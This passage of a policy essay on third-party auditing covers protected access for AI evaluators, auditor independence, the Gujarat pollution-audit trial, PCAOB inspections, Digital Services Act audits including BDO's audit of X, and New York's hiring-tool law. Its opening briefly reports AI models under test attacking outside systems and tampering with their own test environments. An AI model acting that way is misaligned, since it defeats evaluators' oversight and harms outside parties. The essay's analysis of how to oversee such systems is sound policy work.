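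None of these tools deals with the danger that appeared in the summer of 2026, when models under test attacked outside systems. Trask, Messing and colleagues suggest that an enclave could shut down a model that tampered with its own test environment, because the attestation would no longer match. This would not stop an agent from using a permitted internet connection to attack someone else. The evaluator could cut the connection, but that would make the test less realistic.

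A developer can therefore reasonably refuse to send its weights to an auditor's office. Refusing the test itself is much harder to justify, unless the developer can explain why no available form of protected access would be safe enough. The law could require that explanation and, as in the Dun & Bradstreet case, let an authority decide whether to accept it. The authority would need its own security experts to check the developer's claims.

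## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor can have deep access to a system, protect confidential information and still write a misleading report. If a company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else next year, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. The Framework Convention sets no standard of independence for auditors. A government that wants one should base it on verifiable facts, because almost any auditor will claim to be independent.

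### What to check

| Question | Where to find the answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | Record of the appointment | The company can replace an auditor whose report it dislikes |
| Who pays? | The contract and the auditor's accounts | One client provides much of the auditor's income |
| Who sets the questions? | The scope agreed before work starts | The company has removed awkward topics |
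| What other business do they do together? | A public register of interests | The auditor helped design what it now examines |
| Who may publish? | The publication terms | The company has a veto, or readers must sign a confidentiality agreement |
| Who checks the auditor's work? | Inspection reports and repeated tests | Nobody ever repeats a test |

Many established audit systems would fail the first two checks. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares 13 American systems, in areas from organic food to nursing homes. Ten use third-party auditors. In six of them, the audited company selects and pays a private auditor, while in the other four a regulator sends public officials. All six company-paid systems require accredited auditors, but only two make them rotate between clients.

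There is good evidence that these arrangements affect results. According to studies that Raji and colleagues collected, car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one and are less likely to return to an emissions testing station that fails their car. Stations with more services to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. However, one study of company takeovers found that selling other services did not affect the quality of independent experts' reports.

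Two companies that sell hiring software have influenced their own audits. HireVue commissioned an audit from a consultancy called ORCAA, controlled its scope and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading the results. Pymetrics helped frame the questions its auditors asked. This doesn't prove that the auditors' findings were wrong, but a rejected job applicant couldn't know what they might have found with different questions. Raji and colleagues argue that an outside audit may work no better than an internal one if the company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and sets the scope, and the findings have few consequences.

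### The trial in Gujarat

Most of this evidence comes from comparing auditors who already worked under different conditions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) instead reports a randomised trial that changed the conditions, run with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. The plants in the trial hired and paid private audit firms, which were supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit,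 while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The trial included all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these private audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

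- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

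To measure accuracy, the researchers took the auditor's reading *a* for each pollutant, subtracted the repeat reading *b*, and divided by σ, the standard deviation of the repeat readings, which measures how widely they vary:

Δ = (a − b) / σ

Suppose an auditor reported 29 milligrams per litre on a measure of water pollution with a legal limit of 30, and the college found 191. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation of 203 would give the auditor a score of about −0.8. The researchers averaged the water scores and the air scores separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed at 45,000.

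Under the old system, auditors often invented results. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In repeat measurements at the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, or 23 percentage points, but auditors still placed 39% of smoke readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported violations more often at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining the trial, although the estimate is less certain when it also accounts for each plant's true pollution.

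About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the researchers' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%, a figure that does not appear in the paper's main results. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. A few extreme readings also influenced the average, and the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1%.

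Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the trial doesn't show how much random assignment would have achieved alone. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which is weaker evidence that the bonus helped. The researchers had good reasons to combine the reforms. An auditor whom nobody checks could take a higher fee and carry on as before, and a plant that can still choose its auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays.

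The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued its benefits at $7,300. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations and supported the study, Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random across the state, and plants pay a fixed price. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people repeating the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

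### From factories to AI systems

A developer that hires its own evaluator creates the same conflict of interest as a plant that hires its own pollution auditor. Duflo and colleagues think this problem exists in all third-party audit markets, but they caution that their results may not apply in other sectors, so it is less clear whether the same remedy would work for AI.

The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy. Two teams that sample the same chimney within a fortnight should get similar readings, so a pattern of large gaps suggests carelessness or fraud. But two honest teams that try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may get very different results because one is more skilled. A regulator that cut the less successful team's pay would be penalizing a lack of skill rather than dishonesty, though it might want to penalize both.

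Other parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat. If an auditor ran 3,000 past claims through the benefits agency's fraud-scoring tool, a second auditor could run the same claims through the same version and should get the same error rates. For open-ended tests, the second auditor could at least check the logs to see whether the first had done the work it described.

Random assignment requires auditors who can replace one another. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and each plant visit took about a day. An evaluator may need weeks to learn a frontier developer's systems, and much of that effort would be wasted if a lottery sent it elsewhere the next year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where getting to know a client is expensive. A lottery would better suit AI tools used for hiring or for checking benefits, which are more numerous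 and more alike than frontier models.

Finally, an honest report could lead to penalties for the plant. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases when readings were less than 1.5 times the limit, which probably explains why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up. The White House Accord sets no penalty for ignoring an auditor's findings, so even an honest auditor might change very little.

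### Financial auditing after Enron

Companies listed on a stock exchange also pay their own auditors. Investors are more willing to buy shares if an outsider has checked the accounts, so the company benefits from the audit, and it already has the records the auditor needs. A single shareholder would have little reason to pay for a report that every other shareholder could read for free. Having the company pay can work if the auditor values its reputation more than any one client.

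Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen for consulting as well as auditing. According to Raji and colleagues, many people think Andersen's fear of losing such a lucrative client contributed to accounting that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers, now hires the auditor and sets the fee. The Act restricts the other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit, and requires the partner in charge of an audit to rotate. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require this. The evidence on rotation is mixed, because a new auditor brings a fresh view but knows less about the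 client.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others every three years. Its inspectors choose a sample of each firm's audits, mostly ones that look risky, and examine the files. Part I.A of the published report covers the most serious findings, where the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte, such a finding does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

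These inspections still find many faults. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that 26% of inspected audits at the four largest firms had a Part I.A deficiency in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. In 2025, the rate was 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34% and 33%. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults of some kind in 66% of the brokerage firm audits they examined in 2025. Because inspectors mostly choose risky audits, the rates for all audits are probably lower.

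The sudden improvement at the Big Four has raised suspicions. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the improvement from 2024 to 2025 was due to random variation. The firms may have done better work, but the inspectors may also have become more lenient. Ellis (2026) notes that the PCAOB had new leadership and a smaller budget, and was under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate. But the inspectors still found serious faults in about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they can't have stopped looking for faults altogether.

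Financial auditors often fail to collect enough evidence, despite detailed standards, professional exams and more than a century of practice, so it would be surprising if AI auditors did better without anyone checking them. Inspection seems to help. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to PCAOB inspection did better work than foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could not inspect. But a government can weaken an inspector by replacing its leaders or cutting its budget, and outsiders may then struggle to tell whether a good result reflects good audits or weak inspection.

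### Five ways to organise AI audits

| Design | Who selects | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-paid auditor | The company | The company | Quick to start | The auditor wants to be hired again |
| Accredited pool | A regulator, by lottery | The company, at a fixed price | The company can't shop for leniency | It needs many interchangeable auditors |
| Levy | The body that runs the fund | All companies covered | No client controls the fee | Companies may lobby the body |
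| Government evaluators | The government | Taxpayers | Legal powers and secure facilities | Politicians may interfere |
| Protected researchers | The researchers themselves | Universities, charities or news organisations | They choose the questions and can publish | They usually have only black-box access |

The White House Accord uses the first design. Desai (2026) criticises it in *Schellman CEO* for not defining who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and outside reviews of auditors' work. The criticism is correct, although Desai's firm sells AI audits and would probably benefit from accreditation rules that kept out cheaper rivals.

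*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stricter rules for company-paid auditors. Their pay should not depend on the results, and they should keep audit work strictly separate from consulting. People who move between an audit firm and a company it audits should wait before working on that company's audits. The firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. Staying below that would be hard in a market this small. A firm that audited only the Accord's six signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17% of its income from each client. It would need other customers, or the rule would need a higher limit.

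These rules reduce the conflict of interest, but the company still decides who gets the next contract. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer to have a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or to pay auditors from a central fund. They also propose an oversight board, modelled on the PCAOB, that could discipline auditors and forbid them to sell other services to the companies they audit.

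Auditors would need accreditation to enter the pool. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and further certificates for specialities such as cybersecurity or biological risks. People without a certificate could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor. This seems sensible for a young field, because a strict exam written today might test methods that are out of date in a year. A certificate shows that someone is competent, but it is little evidence that they will report bad news, since Gujarat's auditors all had certificates too.

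A levy need not be expensive. If each of the Accord's six signatories had a $1 million audit every year and a second team repeated a fifth of the work, the total would be about $7.2 million a year, or $1.2 million per company. The $1 million figure is roughly the lowest estimate for the second of the four assurance levels. Deciding who runs the fund is harder. If the companies control its board, they could appoint lenient auditors jointly instead of separately. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that a body overseeing AI auditors have several sources of funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. It also suggests letting more than one government appoint and remove board members, an arrangement that might have protected the PCAOB from a change of administration.

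Insurers could pay instead. An insurer that expects to cover a company's losses wants an accurate estimate of the risk, so it has little reason to hire a lenient auditor. But it cares mainly about harms that lead to insurance claims. If wrongly accused benefit claimants rarely sue, their treatment would hardly affect the insurer's costs. Some insurers have also begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, so they would have no reason to pay for audits of it.

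Government evaluators don't depend on the companies they test for future contracts, and the law can give them powers that no private firm has. They can still miss important problems. The US standards agency NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition until outside researchers published an audit of commercial systems. When it did, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white people.

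Independent researchers found that problem partly because nobody else chose what they studied. But they take legal risks. According to Raji and colleagues, Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action. The EU's Code of Practice includes a promise not to retaliate against researchers who test in good faith, and a law could extend that promise to every company. *Frontier AI Auditing* supports such a "safe harbour" for researchers who follow responsible disclosure practices. Such conditions are necessary because a careless tester can cause damage.

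Researchers can't replace regular audits, since they investigate what interests them and may ignore a dull but harmful benefits tool for years. They could work well alongside any of the other designs. For example, a regulator could use their complaints to decide which systems to audit first. It would also need to add some systems at random, because poorer people tend to complain less.

### Are there enough independent auditors?

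Few people know how to test frontier models, and they have close ties to the companies that build them. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated that non-profits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff working on safety evaluations of frontier AI. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20 employees, and METR had between 21 and 50. The UK AI Security Institute had over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Ordinary security auditors are easier to find, but few specialise in attacks on AI models.

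Most private evaluators rely on a mix of charitable donations and payments from AI companies. Free access to models and computing power, such as the computing credits METR received from OpenAI, can also create dependence. Many experts own shares in AI companies, often because they used to work for one, and may not be able to sell them quickly if the company is private. *Frontier AI Auditing* was written partly by staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that might carry out the audits it recommends, so they have an interest in a larger market. The paper is open about these ties.

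Developers and evaluators can therefore object that strict independence would exclude the few people with the necessary skill. An auditor with no ties to the industry might not know how to find a hidden ability in a model. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to some rules much more than others.

Rules against owning shares in the company or having recently worked for it shrink the pool of eligible auditors, but rules about who assigns the auditor, who pays and who repeats the tests need not exclude anybody. In a trial in Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations when the plant being audited no longer chose or paid them. The trial also had more willing auditors than it needed, partly because the fees were better. A government could make similar changes for AI audits without excluding any qualified evaluator.

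Even rules that disqualify some specialists may leave enough auditors. Suppose there are 300 specialists and half have a disqualifying tie. The other 150 could provide ten-person teams for 15 companies at once, more than the number of leading developers. This estimate is generous, because many of the 300 already work for governments and some tests need rare skills. If only four people can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and three of them own shares in its developer, a strict ban on such ties would leave only one person to do the test.

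A sensible compromise is to apply the strictest rules to the lead auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, while others on the team may own them if they disclose it. A recent employee of the company could do a specific technical task but not lead the audit. The biological weapons expert could then run the tests, while someone else would interpret the results and sign the report. But the lead auditor might understand too little to disagree with the expert. It would help if a second expert repeated some of the tests, even one with shares in a rival company, since that expert would at least be biased in the other direction.

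The pool of auditors can also grow. Universities have many researchers with the right technical skills, and *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes training them to work on audits part-time. They could begin by repeating other auditors' tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, before leading audits themselves. Fear of lawsuits may discourage small audit firms, because a developer could sue over a report that hurt its share price, and the damages might far exceed the fee. The law could protect auditors who follow accepted methods but should still hold careless ones responsible.

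The shortage is a much weaker excuse in the case of the benefits agency's tool. Testing it for errors and discrimination requires statistics, some knowledge of benefits law and access to past claims, so many universities and consultancies could do it. A state audit office could draw the auditor by lot from an accredited list and pay it from a fund to which all vendors of such tools contribute. The agency shouldn't choose the auditor, because it bought the tool and a bad report would embarrass it as well as the vendor.

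## Compulsory audits of online platforms and hiring tools

Two laws already make companies hire independent auditors for their algorithmic systems. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire. Both let the company choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat did before the trial. But a DSA auditor can ask for almost anything a platform has, while a New York auditor needs little more than a table of hiring figures.

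The EU counts its rules on online platforms among the laws through which it will implement the Council of Europe treaty, so it may one day cite audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA) as part of how it meets the treaty's provisions on testing.

### One yearly cycle under the DSA

Article 37 of the DSA requires a service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the European Commission has designated it as "very large". The auditor checks whether the service has met its duties under the DSA's third chapter, from answering users' complaints to assessing "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* sets out the audit procedure.

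The company picks an auditor and must check that it is independent and competent. The company may hire several firms together, and an auditor that knows little about algorithms may subcontract that part. The company and the auditor then sign an agreement that lists the duties to be examined, the deadlines and a way to settle disputes. The auditor must attach this agreement to its report.

Before testing starts, the company gives the auditor a description of its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance and an explanation of the relevant algorithms. It must then give the auditor "all data necessary", including personal data, and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff and premises. The duty extends to subcontractors, such as firms that moderate content for a platform. The AI Act requires a notified body to exhaust other means before it examines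 a model, but the Delegated Regulation has no such condition.

The auditor then works out where it is most likely to reach a wrong conclusion, and plans its tests accordingly. It must test the company's internal controls for every duty, but it has to test an algorithm only if it has "reasonable doubts" or thinks a test is necessary. The Regulation's recitals suggest ambitious methods, including collecting data from the live service and trying to defeat its safeguards. The auditor chooses its own samples, without interference from the company, and must justify their size.

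For each duty, the auditor gives a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with "high but not absolute" confidence. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 75 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. Readers who want to compare platforms have to read the separate conclusions.

If the audit opinion is not positive, the company has one month to respond in an audit implementation report. It can refuse a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. It must publish both reports within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information and details that would endanger security or harm users, but it must send the complete version, with its reasons for each removal, to the Commission and the national regulator.

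### Conflicts of interest and rotation

Article 37 of the DSA, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires auditors to be independent of the company and free of conflicts of interest. A firm may not do the audit if it sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before, and it must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. The fee may not depend on the result. No firm may audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row.

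The European Commission interprets "other services" broadly to include training, software development and private tests of a platform's content moderation. But a firm may audit a platform's financial accounts and its DSA compliance at the same time, so it could hesitate to upset a client that pays it for both.

The DSA's ten-year rotation rule is weak. Gujarat limited an audit firm to three years at one plant even before the trial. The first DSA audits covered a period that began in 2023, so the rule cannot force any platform to change its auditor before 2033. The rules also do not stop a platform from dropping an auditor after one year because it disliked the report.

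### BDO's audit of X

X (formerly Twitter) replaced its auditor, the consultancy FTI Consulting, after the first round of audits in 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes FTI as the only auditor in that round to reach negative conclusions on how a platform managed systemic risks. FTI found basic gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommendation algorithm, its advertising and its use of data. X told FTI that it had assessed data-related risks separately, but failed to produce the assessment. It then declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, partly because the Commission was already investigating the same duties.

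X hired the accounting firm BDO for the second round of audits, in 2025. That is the latest round with nearly complete results, because platforms are still publishing their 2026 reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 August 2024 | Start of the audited period |
| 26 March 2025 | X and BDO agree on terms |
| 30 June 2025 | End of the audited period |
| 1 September 2025 | BDO completes its report |
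| September 2025 | X writes its response |
| Late November 2025 | Platforms publish the second round of reports |
| 5 December 2025 | The Commission fines X €120 million |
| 16 July 2026 | The Commission accepts X's plan to comply |

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (BDO, 2025) covers 75 duties. BDO judged X compliant with 51 of them, sometimes with comments. For another 14, X reported that the situation the duty covers had never arisen, so BDO examined the design of X's procedures but did not test whether they worked.

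One of those 14 is the duty to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. It is surprising that a social network of X's size encountered no such user in ten months. Whether it did depends on what "frequently" means, and the terms of the audit made X responsible for interpreting the law. An auditor with access to moderation records could have searched them for repeat offenders using its own definition of "frequently".

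BDO reached no conclusion on the other ten duties, because the Commission was investigating X over them. These duties included assessing and reducing systemic risks, avoiding deceptive design, keeping a public archive of advertisements and giving researchers access to public data. BDO argued that the investigations suggested X might not be complying, and that because BDO had not seen the evidence behind them, it could not plan suitable tests.

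BDO's overall opinion was "negative" because ten duties went unexamined, though it had found no breach. Without those ten, BDO explained, the opinion would have been "positive with comments". The Delegated Regulation reserves a negative opinion for audits with at least one negative conclusion. Where an auditor can't reach a conclusion, the regulation requires it to explain why. BDO's label could mislead in either direction. A casual reader might think BDO had caught X breaking the law, while X could fairly reply that its auditor had found nothing wrong.

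BDO made no recommendations on the duties covered in X's response, so X had none to carry out (X, 2025). X also said it had controls in place for each of the ten duties under investigation.

Three months later, the Commission fined X for breaching transparency duties on its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, two of the subjects that BDO had left out. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X has since promised to improve the archive's search features and give eligible researchers free access to public data. X has six months, until about mid-January 2027, to make the changes. It must then have an outside auditor assess them, and this time it must carry out every recommendation.

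The Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, thought the plan's audit measures were insufficient. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. X is also challenging the fine in court, and the US government has announced it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

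Outsiders can't easily judge BDO's independence. BDO declares that it has provided X with no prohibited services but does perform other "permissible professional services" for the company. The published report replaces the contract with the word "confidential". BDO also examined X's duty to hire an independent auditor, so it was in effect ruling on its own appointment, and it did not find X in breach.

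### Results from other platforms

X's audit was unusual mainly because X had changed auditors. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports by December 2025, only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, had done so. Google, for example, kept the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) for its second audit. EY and two other large firms, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits.

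The results improved between the rounds. The table combines overall results from Gjorgjiev (2026) with a breakdown of separate conclusions from KPMG (2026).

| | First round, 2024 | Second round, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services due for an audit | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative result | 18 | 19 |
| Conclusions that were positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

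Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round of Digital Services Act audits. In the second round, content moderation received the most negative opinions, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*.

KPMG, which audits platforms under this law and has an interest in presenting the system as a success, describes these figures as a steady improvement. It may be right, since platforms had a year to fix the faults that auditors had found. But the number of negative conclusions can also fall because an auditor reaches no conclusion. FTI gave negative conclusions on X's risk management, and BDO later gave none, positive or negative, although nobody had shown that it had improved.

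Researchers have mostly criticised how the auditors reached their conclusions. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook used the text of the law as its standard, sometimes adding Facebook's own definition of a vague term. For instance, Facebook applies its rule for users who "frequently" post illegal content starting at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. EY never explained whether that was strict enough. Its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law, and its report made Meta responsible for "making interpretations, defining ambiguous terms".

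The Delegated Regulation gives the auditors some support for this, since it requires them to base their criteria on information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel replies that Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the law, and that an auditor who adopts the company's reading of the law will only find out whether the company follows that reading. Holznagel's argument is stronger, because the Regulation provides for auditors to comment on benchmarks they find inadequate, which they could hardly do if they had to accept them.

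The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms examined the duty to let influencers label paid content. The auditors seemed to understand the duty differently, and some were more thorough than others, but all of them found the platforms compliant.

The audits were especially weak on algorithms. In its report on YouTube, EY gives no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may contain biases and may not work as intended. Holznagel points out that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms. EY had access to YouTube's code, since it compared the code and documentation with YouTube's public description of how it recommends videos. But it apparently did not assess the risks of those recommendations itself.

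Auditors similarly treated systemic risk assessment as a matter of procedure. They checked that a platform had a method for scoring risks and had documented its results, but rarely whether it had missed a risk or scored one too low. Albert gives the example of the rule that platforms must assess the risks of new features likely to have a "critical impact" before launching them. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to make such an assessment, but did not identify any launch that should have had one. Albert accepts that the duties were new and had no settled benchmarks. Caution was understandable in these conditions, because a client or regulator might later prove an auditor wrong.

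The refusal to examine duties that the Commission is investigating is harder to defend. It follows guidance from the European Contact Group, an association of large accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. The firms say the Commission may have important evidence that they haven't seen. Albert thinks they also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them. But EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests on these duties, so the company was not withholding access. Auditors never see all the evidence, and a "high but not absolute" level of confidence allows for that.

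The Delegated Regulation arguably requires auditors to examine duties that are under investigation. External signs of a problem can give an auditor reasonable doubts, which oblige it to test. Holznagel would count the opening of an investigation as such a sign. FTI examined duties under investigation, and its findings on X show that the work was possible. By the end of 2025 the Commission had not formally settled the question, although a short statement might have been enough.

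The reports are often too vague for readers to judge what an auditor did. Albert notes that researchers had trouble working out which methods and evidence the auditors used.

The audits have still produced useful information. The public now knows how platforms define many of their duties, and FTI documented failures at X that nobody outside the company could have confirmed. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI has just found another client, the pornography site Pornhub, non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Pornhub refuses to introduce age verification across its site because, it says, this would threaten adults' privacy and drive users to less safe sites. FTI rejected that reasoning. The findings show that an auditor can criticise a client that pays it, but they have not persuaded Pornhub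 to change its position.

Clearer official standards may help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and most companies compare their practices with them in their 2026 risk assessments. Auditors who apply the guidelines no longer have to choose between a platform's definition and their own.

The next rounds of DSA audits will include ChatGPT. The Commission has designated it as a very large online search engine, with additional duties from the end of December 2026, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Under the Delegated Regulation's timetable, its first audit should be complete by the end of 2027 and public by the end of March 2028. The Regulation already mentions chat functions based on large language models as something an auditor may have to examine. OpenAI's auditor will therefore be legally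 entitled to access data, systems and staff as far as the audit of DSA duties requires, whereas METR received such access only by invitation.

### New York City's test for hiring tools

New York City adopted Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it uses such a tool.

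The city's rules of 2023 define the test. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a supermarket chain uses a hiring tool that selects 250 of 1,000 women and 400 of 1,000 men for interview. The selection rates are 25% for women and 40% for men, so the ratio for women is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, meaning a woman is 62.5% as likely as a man to get an interview.

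Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the chain could publish its figure and keep using the tool without breaking that law. US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and the tool's ratio would be well below that. The figure might help a rejected applicant who sued under discrimination law.

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race, such as Black women. The test doesn't cover age or disability, and the auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The test also doesn't measure whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that chose applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.

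Many hiring tools score applicants instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but this comparison can hide a large disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1, which indicates no disparity. If an employer interviews only the 200 best scorers, and 150 of them are men, the interview rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

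An auditor can calculate all these figures from counts or a list of scores without querying the tool, which requires less than black-box access. This makes the test cheap and exposes almost none of the vendor's secrets. But the auditor of the chain's tool would learn only that women do worse, not whether the cause was the training data, the threshold or a question about gaps in employment.

The city's rules exclude auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, who work for the employer or vendor, or who have a financial interest in either. The rules do not require auditors to be accredited or rotated, and the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor.

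The law's biggest weakness is that employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the tool's output will "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the 2023 rules, this means that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters see a tool's score alongside a CV could decide that they give the two equal weight and skip the audit. It does not have to publish that decision.

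If an employer has no audit on its website, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, doesn't use a hiring tool, or has decided that its tool falls outside the law's definition. The DSA avoids this problem because the Commission names the services the law covers. When the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published reports with the others in the second round, Gjorgjiev could name them.

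### What a state could copy

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Services that the Commission has designated | Employers whose tools meet the definition, which they apply themselves |
| Access | All necessary data, systems, staff and premises, including subcontractors' | Hiring figures or scores by group |
| Independence | Limits on other services, no fees that depend on the result, ten-year limit | No role in the tool and no financial interest in the employer or vendor |
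| Publication | Redacted report and the company's response; regulators get the full text | Summary with the ratios |
| Duty to act on the result | Respond within a month, with reasons for any refusal | None |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide annual turnover | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones |

New York's individual fines are small, but each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, so using one unaudited tool for a year could cost an employer up to about $546,000. The city must first discover the violations, which is difficult because the employer has control over the definition.

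A state that wanted to give auditors real access under the treaty could copy the DSA's access rule almost word for word. That rule would solve the benefits agency's problem with its vendor, because the duty to cooperate covers data and systems that a contractor holds. The state could also copy the DSA's publication rules, which let a regulator compare the public report with the full one.

The DSA audits also suggest that access alone achieves little. EY could inspect YouTube's code but still gave no assurance on its algorithms. A state should therefore specify what the auditor must decide. For the fraud-scoring tool, the law could require the auditor to determine whether seasonal workers suffer more false alarms than other claimants, using the regulator's definition of a false alarm. It should also state that auditors may not skip a question because of an official investigation.

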